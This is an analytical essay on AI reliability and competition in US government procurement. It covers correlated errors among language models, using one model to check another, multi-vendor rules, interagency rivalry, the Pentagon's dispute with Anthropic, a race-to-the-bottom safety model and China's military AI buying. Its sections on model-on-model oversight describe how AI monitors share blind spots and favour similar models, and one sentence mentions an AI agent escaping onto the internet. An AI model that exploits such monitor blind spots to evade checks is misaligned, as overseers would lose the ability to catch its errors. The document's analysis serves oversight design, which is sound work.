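Making several versions of a program used to multiply its cost. Language models have made code so cheap that people are again experimenting with writing many programs to the same specification, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Agencies can also use one model to check another's answers at little expense. How well both practices work depends on how often different models make the same mistakes, which researchers have measured several times since 2025.

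Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers on large sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set, answered by 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On another set, answered by 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but more accurate models also tended to, even when they came from different companies.

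Models from different companies may not differ much. A Google model and one from Writer, a smaller company, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. If one agency had bought the Google model and another the Writer model, they might have thought their systems were independent.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trend in 130 models. More capable models made more similar mistakes, on a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. The researchers also had models grade each other's answers without an answer key. Every grader tended to favor models that resembled it, even after adjusting for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only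 67% of the answers from a better model in another family.

Larger panels don't solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. On the main dataset, the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the equivalent number of independent votes, 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen with independent judges. An answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, so some of those items may be ambiguous. Human annotators were also correlated, but less so, with the equivalent of about four to six independent votes across the three datasets.

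*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including the Pentagon suppliers OpenAI, Google and xAI, on competition mathematics questions. All 67 models failed on the same 17 of the 330 questions (5.2%), a small enough number that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A statistical model built from the correlations between pairs predicted about 2.3%, which suggests that comparing models two at a time understates how often a whole group will fail together. Checking one model against another can still help when all of them are wrong, because mathematics questions have many possible wrong answers, and if the models gave different ones, a reviewer would at least see a disagreement.

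Separate models are less likely to give different wrong answers when the questions are multiple-choice. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a vote can discard a correct answer. Sending disagreements to a person would often be better, much as the Swedish railway turned its signals red when its systems disagreed.

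### Choosing a model from another company

The most direct evidence on mixing suppliers comes from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They tested 15 models from five families on true and false claims, and measured how often two models both accepted the same false one. If each checker has error rate *p* and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the rate of shared misses is:

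*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 when the researchers read the models' judgments from their internal activity. But the mixed pairs together accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With a second method of reading the internal activity, the mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

The benefit is small partly because error rates are high. If two checkers each miss 2% of faults, the formula gives shared misses of about 0.75% at a correlation of 0.36 and 0.55% at 0.26, so using different families would remove about a quarter of the shared misses. Two independent checkers would share only 0.04%. Nobody seems to have shown that the correlations stay the same when models make so few mistakes. If they do, mixing suppliers would be more useful for very accurate checkers than it was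 in this experiment.

These correlations also suggest that the earlier example with three checkers was optimistic. It assumed that a tenth of misses are shared, which implies a correlation of about 0.1, since the shared fraction *β* roughly equals the correlation when errors are rare. At 0.3, which is closer to the measurements, all three checkers would miss a fault about 6 times in a thousand instead of 2.

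Gorbett and colleagues offer an easy way to find some shared errors when nobody has an answer key, as often happens in intelligence work. A reviewer asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether one number is larger than another and whether it is smaller. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. In the models' written answers, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of shared errors. It misses errors when both models are consistently wrong, and well-trained models are more likely to fail that way.

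### Many agencies, few suppliers

Many American agencies use AI, but they increasingly get it through the same systems. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal initially offered only Google's Gemini. On August 31, 2026, the department added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and of Grok, which Starshield AI supplies (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon has cleared all three for sensitive unclassified work. Chen's test included models from the same three families, though the Pentagon's versions may behave differently.

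The Pentagon had also planned to offer Anthropic's Claude, until the dispute over the company's usage limits. The department designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered personnel to remove its products from national security systems, so a single department's decision took a supplier away from every component at once. In August 2026, a federal judge ruled the designation illegal.

The Maven Smart System is even more concentrated. Palantir built it, and the Super Intelligence Office runs it. Vincent reported that its use across the military has surged in 2026, partly because Pentagon leaders directed the office to make it a formal, long-term program. The Pentagon also plans to put AI agents into command systems such as Maven, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).

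If Maven confuses two similar vehicles, analysts at two commands may both report an armored column at the same place. A general may treat the second report as confirmation, although both could come from the same software error. Separate staffs looking at separate sources might have disagreed. A single shared system also has advantages, since an engineer who finds the error can fix it for every command, and testers have only one system to examine. But counting the agencies that use AI is a poor way to tell how many independent judgments the government is getting.

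### How much the multi-vendor order adds

NSPM-11 addresses part of this problem. The White House complained that earlier administrations had "fostered dangerous dependencies on single vendors", and gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to change their purchasing so they can quickly adopt advanced models from several companies. The stated aims are to avoid dependence and to give officials models as good as the public's, and they do not include catching errors.

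The order should help most with continuity. If one company goes bankrupt, suffers a cyberattack or has a dispute with the government, agencies with another approved model can keep working. Shared mistakes hardly matter for this purpose, as long as the models don't become unavailable together. The dispute with Anthropic shows why agencies might need a backup. The benefit is smaller if their prompts, data formats and software work with only one company's model, or if every model runs through the same portal, which can also go down.

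The order adds some diversity that could help catch mistakes, but probably much less than the number of vendors implies. When an officer picks one of the three models and uses its answer, the other two don't check it. Even if the portal put an important question to all three, the evidence suggests they would often make the same error. If half the staff used one model and half another, the government would mostly be spreading its exposure across the two models, like the agencies served by three suppliers in the table.

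Other parts of the same memorandum encourage practices that could make several agencies' systems fail in the same way. It directs agencies to set up joint exchanges of data and models for shared missions, so a corrupted dataset or flawed model could reach several agencies. And if agencies adopt the standard test methods it calls for, their testers could all miss the same type of fault, whichever vendor's model they were testing.

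The memorandum removes one cause of simultaneous failure by requiring that no company be able to disable or materially change a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. A vendor's unannounced update should therefore no longer be able to break every agency's tools at once. But if officials are slow to approve a repair, a known flaw could remain in all of them for longer. The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. There are so few leading suppliers that removing one would undo much of the variety the multi-vendor order is meant to create, although agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year.

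Agencies could choose a checking model that rarely makes the same mistakes as the main model on their own test cases. The checking model should still be accurate, since avoiding the main model's mistakes is little help if it makes many others. Chen found that, among models of similar quality, a varied group did better than repeated answers from one model. For some tasks, a different kind of check may be better still. For example, a radar track or an analyst who has not yet seen the model's answer could expose an error in an image that two language models would both miss.

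Someone also has to know what the agencies' systems have in common. A project manager in the Navy can't easily find out whether the Army's supposedly separate tool uses the same base model as the Navy's or was trained on the same labeled images. A central inventory that recorded the base model, main datasets and supplier for each use case would let reviewers check for this overlap.

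## Rivalry between agencies as a check and as a race

A second team may be able to find faults in an AI system but have no reason to look for them, and rivalry can provide that reason. If the Army and the Air Force both want money for similar tools, each benefits if the other's tool is found to be defective. But each also benefits from finishing first, and may skip tests to do so.

To work as a check, a rival agency needs enough expertise to recognize a fault, a motive to report it, and someone to report it to, preferably someone who can act. The motive is a problem because a rival benefits from exaggerated faults as well as real ones. When American intelligence agencies estimated the Soviet missile force around 1960, the Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave the highest figures. The Army and Navy, which were competing with it for money, gave lower ones. The lower figures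 were closer to the truth, but a president could not have known that from the services' motives, since all of them had something to gain.

### The dissents on Iraq's weapons

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons, which gave policymakers the agencies' joint judgment. It concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. An agency that disagrees with an estimate can record its dissent in the text, and two did so on the nuclear question.

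Much of the nuclear argument was about high-strength aluminum tubes Iraq had been trying to buy. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Energy Department's analysts, who could consult centrifuge engineers at the national laboratories, thought the tubes were probably for something else. The tubes' dimensions matched those of an artillery rocket Iraq already made. The State Department's intelligence bureau accepted Energy's view of the tubes and also found no compelling case that Iraq had a comprehensive nuclear weapons program. It called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious".

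The dissenters were right. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons after the 2003 invasion, found no sign that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program after 1991.

Experts found the error and reported it, but the majority view prevailed, since a dissent does not block an estimate. The public version the CIA released that month said that "some" specialists believed the tubes were for conventional weapons, but did not identify these specialists as the government's centrifuge experts. A reader would have assumed that the majority knew more. Members of Congress could read the classified text, which named the dissenting agencies, but the Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators had read past the summary before voting on the war.

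The Energy Department also softened its dissent. It rejected the main piece of evidence that Iraq was reviving its nuclear program but still agreed with the majority that the revival was under way. One of its analysts later told the presidential commission on the intelligence failure that the department had not wanted to deny the revival just before a war. An agency can have the right experts and still hesitate to oppose the other agencies when the president's preference is obvious.

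Rivalry hardly helped on biological weapons. Much of that case depended on an informant known as Curveball, who was in German custody and whom American officers had not questioned. The agencies were reading the same bad reports, which is a common-cause failure. Even the two dissents on the tubes were little more than one independent opinion, because State relied on Energy's experts.

Officials who review AI could avoid some of this with little effort by naming the dissenting agency in every version of a decision, describing that agency's expertise, and requiring the person who approves the system to answer the objection in writing.

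### Two weapons laboratories

The United States has had two rival laboratories for designing nuclear weapons since 1952, when the Atomic Energy Commission opened one at Livermore, California, to compete with Los Alamos in New Mexico. The physicist Edward Teller had complained that Los Alamos was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. Both laboratories now belong to the Energy Department, and each is responsible for its own warhead designs.

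The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon in a test since 1992, so designers cannot settle disagreements about an aging warhead by detonating one. Instead, designers at each laboratory review the other's work, using computer codes that the two laboratories developed separately. By law, each laboratory director also writes an annual assessment of the weapons. The Secretaries of Energy and Defense must pass these assessments to the president unchanged, a guarantee that the centrifuge experts did not have in 2002.

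In *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), a National Academies committee found that peer review at the laboratories was healthy but that real competition to design weapons had nearly disappeared. It recommended new design contests that would go as far as building prototypes. Reviewers who never design anything may eventually lose the ability to judge designs, and AI testers who never build a model could lose the ability to judge models in the same way.

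Having a rival laboratory did not prevent every serious mistake. Livermore's warhead for the early Polaris submarine missile had a safety wire in its core that a motor was supposed to pull out when the weapon was armed. In the 1960s, after Los Alamos had been checking and competing with Livermore for more than a decade, technicians found that the wire could become brittle and jam. A large share of the warheads would probably have failed to explode.

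Rival AI offices often lack two features of this arrangement. Each laboratory has the clearances and data to examine the other's designs, whereas an Army team may have no access to a Navy model or the images used to develop it. Neither laboratory expects to be closed for losing an argument, which also makes admitting a fault less risky.

### The Army blocks the Air Force's chatbot

In April 2025 the Army blocked NIPRGPT, an Air Force chatbot, from its networks. The Air Force Research Laboratory had released the chatbot in June 2024 so that troops would not paste sensitive information into commercial products. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*, more than 80,000 people tried it within three months, and 700,000 people across the Pentagon eventually used it.

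Waterman reported in *Army Blocks Air Force's AI Program Over Data Security Concerns* (2025) that the Army had blocked NIPRGPT, the Air Force's AI program, citing cybersecurity and data governance. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, then confirmed the decision to Breaking Defense (2025) and said NIPRGPT was not the only tool affected.

The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* states that the chatbot already had an Authority to Operate based on federal security controls. This authorization is an official's formal acceptance of a system's security risks, so two services disagreed about whether the same product's risks were acceptable.

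It's hard to tell how much the Army's ban on NIPRGPT was about security. The Army had developed its own chatbot, CamoGPT, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* notes, and its Army Enterprise LLM Workspace went online in May. Garciga said the ban was not meant as "pejorative" and praised the early tools for giving people experience. There appears to be no public report of a breach or a specific flaw in NIPRGPT. An organization with a competing product is more likely to notice a rival's weak security but also more likely to call ordinary security weak, and both were probably true of the Army to some degree.

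The Army had the expertise and the motive to act, and it didn't need to persuade anyone because it controls its own networks. But the block covered only the Army. The Air Force kept NIPRGPT running until December 2025. If the Army's security concerns were justified, hundreds of thousands of people in the other services were exposed for eight more months. If they weren't, the Army's soldiers lost a useful tool. The Pentagon's central AI office later endorsed the Army's Workspace for joint headquarters, but that did not settle whether NIPRGPT was safe.

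The Air Force closed NIPRGPT to make way for GenAI.mil, the department-wide portal. DefenseScoop reported that users had three weeks and minimal guidance to move their data and workflows. The closure ended the disagreement without resolving it. A better procedure would have a central office investigate whenever one component blocks another's AI on security grounds, and send its finding to every component that uses the system.

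### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 parts of the government disagreed about Anthropic and its limits on military use of its model, Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the chronology from a court opinion. In January, Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept them. The company refused, and on March 3 he determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, by September 2.

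At least one agency kept using Anthropic's models, and it was part of the Pentagon. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two sources who said the NSA was using Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking abilities that Anthropic had offered to only a few organizations. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House was discussing wider federal use and that some agencies wanted access. Kelley and DiMolfetta's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026) found that agency technology leaders still had no clear direction by June on whether or how to use Mythos.

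Separately, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. DiMolfetta reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (2026) that the company was disabling two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers. Ten days later, parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5. DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (2026) connected this to the Pentagon's dispute, although the export order may have contributed. The Commerce Department then agreed to lift the controls, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Within about three months, one part of the government had called the company a risk, another had used the company's technology in its work, and a third had controlled its exports.

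In June, NSPM-11 put these differences under a common rule. It orders agencies to end contracts and subcontracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but it does not name Anthropic. It allows one-year exceptions for relationships necessary for national security, such as those for urgent operations, testing or sharing threat intelligence. Agency heads must personally report each exception in writing to the president's science and national security advisers within 30 days. Breaking Defense read the exception as leaving room for the NSA to keep Mythos.

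An agency that disagrees with the blacklist can therefore still act on its own judgment, but only temporarily and under White House oversight. This has an advantage over the situation in April, when the public learned of the NSA's use from anonymous sources, because a written exception gives two senior officials a record to compare with the Pentagon's case against the company.

However, the process may do little to protect dissent inside the Pentagon. The memorandum assigns terminations to the Secretary of Defense for one group of systems and to the Director of National Intelligence for another. The NSA is part of both the Defense Department and the intelligence community, so it is unclear which official would decide for which of its systems. If Hegseth decides, the NSA would have to ask the person who made the designation for an exception. There appears to be no public record of any exception,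 or of what the NSA did when the removal deadline passed.

The NSA's use of Mythos is also only weak evidence that the Pentagon was wrong. The NSA may have agreed that depending on Anthropic was risky and needed the model anyway. Horowitz asked how the country benefits from losing the talent and technology of one of the leading AI companies (Nguyen and Horowitz). That loss is a drawback even if the Pentagon's worries about the company's terms are reasonable.

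Anthropic has won one case and so far lost another. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin, a federal district judge in California, ruled for the company and called the government's actions "illegal and baseless" (FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, 2026). The order blocks the designation challenged in that case and the instruction for federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic. The Pentagon can still stop buying Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

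The second case concerns a parallel designation under a 2018 procurement security law. Anthropic filed it in the federal appeals court in Washington on March 9, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

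On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it probably would.

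### A model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled mathematically how competition to build AI first could lower safety. Each of *n* competing teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

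A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter which team causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by about *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. But if it would have won anyway, the cut only adds *ε* to the risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when this loss equals the gain, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

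If teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones take more risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader only has to move fast enough to discourage the runner-up, so its safety depends on its lead, Δ. In the table, *x* is the winner's capability, and safety is capped at 1.

| What teams know | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster when *µ* is low | Chance of disaster when *µ* is higher |
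|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | *µ*/(*en*) | 1 − *µ*/(*en*), if *µ* < *en* | 0 |
| Only their own | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *nµ*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)], if *µ* < *en* − *e* + 1 | (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ] |
| Everyone's | Δ/*e* | 1 − *µ*/[*e*(*n* + 1)], if *µ* < *e* | 1 − *µ*/[*e*(*n* + 1)] + (*µ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ] |

These formulas give the following chances of disaster at an enmity of 0.5. When *µ* is 1, dropping every precaution is worth as much as the largest possible difference in capability. When *µ* is 4, capability matters much more.

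| Teams | *µ* = 1: nobody's known | *µ* = 1: own known | *µ* = 1: all known | *µ* = 4: nobody's known | *µ* = 4: own known | *µ* = 4: all known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 10 | 80% | 83% | 82% | 20% | 34% | 44% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is in the *µ* = 4 columns, where five teams that know only their own capability are slightly safer than two. This is because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With ten teams, the extra competition outweighs this effect.

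Enmity can matter more than the number of teams. With *µ* at 1 and all capabilities public, cutting the number of teams from five to two lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%. Keeping all five but lowering enmity from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers it from 67% to 22%. Armstrong and colleagues recommend both building trust and encouraging teams to merge.

None of these percentages is a forecast, because nobody has measured enmity between AI teams or the advantage of skipping a test.

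### How well the model fits agencies

Agencies that share a superior should have less enmity toward each other than rival companies or countries do. An Air Force officer would much rather have the Army's targeting system succeed than have it kill American troops. But officers compete for budgets and promotions, and an Army program that loses its mission to the Air Force may close. Hegseth's strategy has the central AI office rank projects by speed and impact, which could increase both enmity and the reward for being fast.

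The ranking also gives teams more information about each other. In the model, teams are always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Publishing every team's capability can be safer or less safe than letting each team know only its own. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Trager, 2024) raises the possibility that an actor that overestimates its rival will put too much into capability and too little into safety. Accurate information could calm such an actor. A central inventory probably helps more than it hurts, especially if it reports each project's safety as well as its speed.

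Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a disaster is equally bad for every team, which fits some AI failures better than others. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that their model gives every competitor a payoff of zero after a disaster. If a Navy maintenance tool fails, the Navy suffers most of the harm, which should make it more careful. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race of this kind, in which developers who ignore safety move faster and avoid its costs but bear the risk themselves. An AI agent that escapes onto the internet would be closer to the disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which harms every team.

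An agency also loses less by coming second than it would in the model. Two services can both keep their chatbots, and the loser of one contest can enter the next. The incentive to rush is stronger when being first secures a mission for years. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the fear of coming second can keep a race going no matter how large the possible catastrophe is. But it concerns the race to artificial general intelligence, where the winner's advantage could be enormous, and few contests between agencies have such a prize.

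The most important difference is that agencies have someone above them who can stop the race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the usual argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side races because it expects the other to. The paper disputes that racing is in either side's interest. Countries have no common superior to get them out of such a dilemma, but the Army and Navy both answer to the Secretary of Defense, who could refuse to field any system below a minimum level of safety. In the model, if that minimum were 0.9, the chance of disaster could not exceed 10%, however many teams competed. A commenter in LessWrong's *ai arms race* discussions also suggested adding a government regulator to the model.

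A minimum safety standard works only if the superior can measure safety and is willing to enforce the standard. A superior who mostly wants speed can make the race worse. Hegseth, for example, gave every military department and command 30 days to name at least three AI projects. They were competitors because AI development was fragmented, but headquarters had them compete on speed.

*International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models how enmity between two states, the gap in their technical knowledge and the tradeoff between safety and performance affect their willingness to cut corners. That tradeoff may vary a great deal between government AI projects. Skipping months of field trials for an autonomous drone saves far more time than removing an alert from a logistics tool.

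### The missile race of the 1950s

The American services have raced each other before. In November 1955 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson approved two missiles with a range of about 1,500 miles, the Air Force's Thor and the Army and Navy's Jupiter. A year later he gave the Air Force sole responsibility for operating land-based missiles of that range, but the Army went on developing Jupiter. An Army colonel, John Nickerson, leaked classified material attacking Wilson's decision, and a court-martial convicted him.

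The Army's Jupiter and the Air Force's Thor both used Rocketdyne engines, and histories of the programs describe a shared weakness in the turbopump, which forces fuel into the engine. After two Jupiters failed late in 1957, the Army stopped launches for several months and installed redesigned pumps, but the Air Force kept launching Thors with the old design. In August 1958, a turbopump failure destroyed the Thor carrying the first American Moon probe.

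This seems to fit the race model in part, because the Air Force accepted more risk to avoid a delay. But the Army was in the same race and stopped. The Army's failures had also revealed a fault in the Air Force's missile, and the Air Force was slow to act on it. A common superior could have ordered both services to make the repair.

The missile programs are an imperfect test of the model. The services were also racing the Soviet Union, which launched Sputnik in October 1957, so a single program would probably have hurried too. The service that came second also lost very little, because the administration put both missiles into production after Sputnik and eventually stationed 60 Thors in Britain and 45 Jupiters in Italy and Turkey.

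After deployment, lightning struck Jupiter missiles in Italy several times and partly armed some of the warheads before the Air Force installed protective towers. Nothing shows that rivalry caused this, and a single, carefully managed program could also have overlooked the risk of lightning.

The rivalry produced information, but the government paid for two expensive missiles to do the same job. Michael Armacost's history of the controversy, *The Politics of Weapons Innovation* (1969), describes how each service attacked the other's claims, so civilian officials heard criticism that neither program would have volunteered about itself. The Army showed that a nose cone could survive reentry if its surface burned away gradually, and the Air Force later adopted the method.

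### Competing on safety

The Navy left the Jupiter program in late 1956, partly because it did not want liquid-fueled rockets aboard submarines, where a leak could kill the whole crew. It developed Polaris, a solid-fueled missile that was safer to carry and, aboard a submarine, very hard for an enemy to find. The Navy won a large share of the nuclear mission with Polaris, and safety was one of the missile's main selling points.

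Rivals can compete on safety whenever it is part of what makes a product useful. One commenter in the LessWrong discussions argued that AI teams would need some safety for their systems to work in the real world. For example, a drone that often attacks the wrong vehicle does its job badly. The Army presented its own chatbot as an improvement partly on security grounds. If safety raises a team's chance of winning, the race model's central assumption, that precautions only slow a team down, is wrong.

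Rivalry rewards safety only if buyers notice it and want it. Sailors could easily imagine a fuel leak in a submarine. A rare error in a targeting model may not appear in a demonstration, so a team that spent a year reducing it could lose to one that spent the year adding features. Independent testing helps by giving careful teams a result they can show buyers.

The Anthropic dispute may discourage vendors from competing on restrictions, whatever the courts decide. The Pentagon treated the company's limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, which Anthropic considered safeguards, as a reason to exclude it. Vendors now have good reason to expect that they will lose business if they refuse particular military uses, though they can still compete on low error rates or resistance to hacking.

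### Several committees watching one agency

Overseers can also be rivals, since several congressional committees can claim jurisdiction over the Pentagon's AI. If one committee ignores an official's warning about an unsafe system, the official can take the warning to another. J. R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman found some evidence for this benefit in *The Congressional Competition to Control Delegated Power* (2003), a study of federal licensing of hydroelectric dams. Pressure from members of Congress with environmental concerns made the energy regulator take its environmental duties more seriously than its main mission encouraged.

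Most of the evidence on overall control is less favorable. In *Influencing the Bureaucracy* (2014), Joshua Clinton, David Lewis and Jennifer Selin used a 2007–2008 survey of federal executives. Executives whose agencies dealt with more committees rated Congress as less influential relative to the White House. The survey measured perceived influence, so it cannot show whether these agencies made more dangerous mistakes. Still, an agency that receives conflicting demands from several committees can follow the one it prefers.

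Sean Gailmard's *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (2009) offers another explanation. An investigation takes a lot of work from the committee that conducts it, but every other committee gets the findings too, so each has a reason to wait for another to investigate. This is the same shirking that Scott Sagan warned about among guards.

The Department of Homeland Security became the standard example of fragmented congressional oversight. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission reported that the department's leaders were appearing before 88 congressional committees and subcommittees, and it urged Congress to give one committee in each chamber the main responsibility for overseeing homeland security. Congress could similarly make one committee in each chamber responsible for checking that the Pentagon has a current inventory of its AI systems and enough people to test them.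 Other committees could still investigate particular systems.

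## China's military-civil fusion

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), is the armed force of the Chinese Communist Party. It answers to a single commission that Xi Jinping chairs, and no rival legislative committees oversee it. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, it buys AI from well over a thousand companies, institutes and universities. The public contracts look more like the American pattern of many builders than the single merged civilian and military program that the policy's name suggests. The main differences from the United States are in who oversees those builders and who can find out when something goes wrong.

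### The policy and who directs it

Military-civil fusion is the policy of drawing civilian firms, universities and technology into military development, and military resources into civilian development. In 1978, Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods, mainly to help the economy. Hu Jintao introduced the current term in 2007, and Xi Jinping later made the policy a central part of his defense program.

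Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has published the most detailed work on how the policy applies to AI. According to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), Beijing wants to give the PLA access to civilian technology and bring competition into a defense industry that a few state-owned firms have long dominated.

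In January 2017 the Party created a commission for military-civil fusion, headed by Xi. It coordinates policy, while other bodies do most of the practical work. The PLA issues the contracts, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees seven universities with close military ties, and some provincial governments have invested in drone makers. Civilian firms can also get subsidies and tax breaks for adapting their products to military use, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Officials have used the term "military-civil fusion" less in public in recent years, though McFaul and colleagues think the goals have stayed the same.

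### How a civilian model reaches a military unit

The process usually starts when a PLA unit or laboratory publishes a request for what it needs. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Some were notices of intent to buy, and others were calls for price quotations or open bids. None was for a major weapons system, most had small budgets, and many allowed only three to six months for the work.

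Companies then bid, though many requests required bidders to have operated for at least three years, which excludes new firms. But an established contractor can install a model that a newer company developed, and requests from these years already named DeepSeek, an AI company founded in 2023. The PLA then publishes an award notice listing the winner and the most competitive bids. A company that does well on a public contract may later get invitation-only work that is not publicly disclosed.

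Someone then has to adapt the product, and the PLA often asks for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. In an October 2024 notice, it asked for GLM models, from the Beijing company Zhipu, to run on a military office network where staff could adapt them for local use, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). A May 2026 request listed four model families that had to work on an internal network with no internet connection. The PLA wanted them for writing software and building AI agents.

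Almost nothing is public about the last step, which is use. The requests do not show whether a contractor delivered a working product or the unit adopted it.

The PLA does enforce some procurement rules. In February 2026 it barred Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a company with 266 employees, from military contracts for a year because it had falsified bidding materials. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026) describes this kind of violation as fairly common. But checking a bidder's paperwork does not test its software, and the short schedules leave little time for testing. To run the roughly 3,000 trials needed to show that an error rate is below 0.1%, a contractor with six months would have to complete more than 16 a day, starting on the day it signed the contract.

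A translation tool doesn't need much testing, and short contracts are a sensible way to find out what works. But a unit may come to rely on a prototype before anyone has tested it as an operational system. American programs that skip some traditional steps face the same risk.

### Many suppliers, with state firms on top

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to pick the notices out of a much larger set, then checked a sample by hand. 3,789 organizations bid, and 1,560 won at least one contract. The researchers looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more, after crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organizations.

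The study sorted the 338 organizations into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", which are companies that don't report any state ownership. The table's counts of state-owned enterprises and their contracts are calculated from the study's other figures. About a quarter of the notices gave no price, so the contract values are incomplete.

| Type of supplier | Organizations | Contracts won | Disclosed value | Average disclosed value |
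|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
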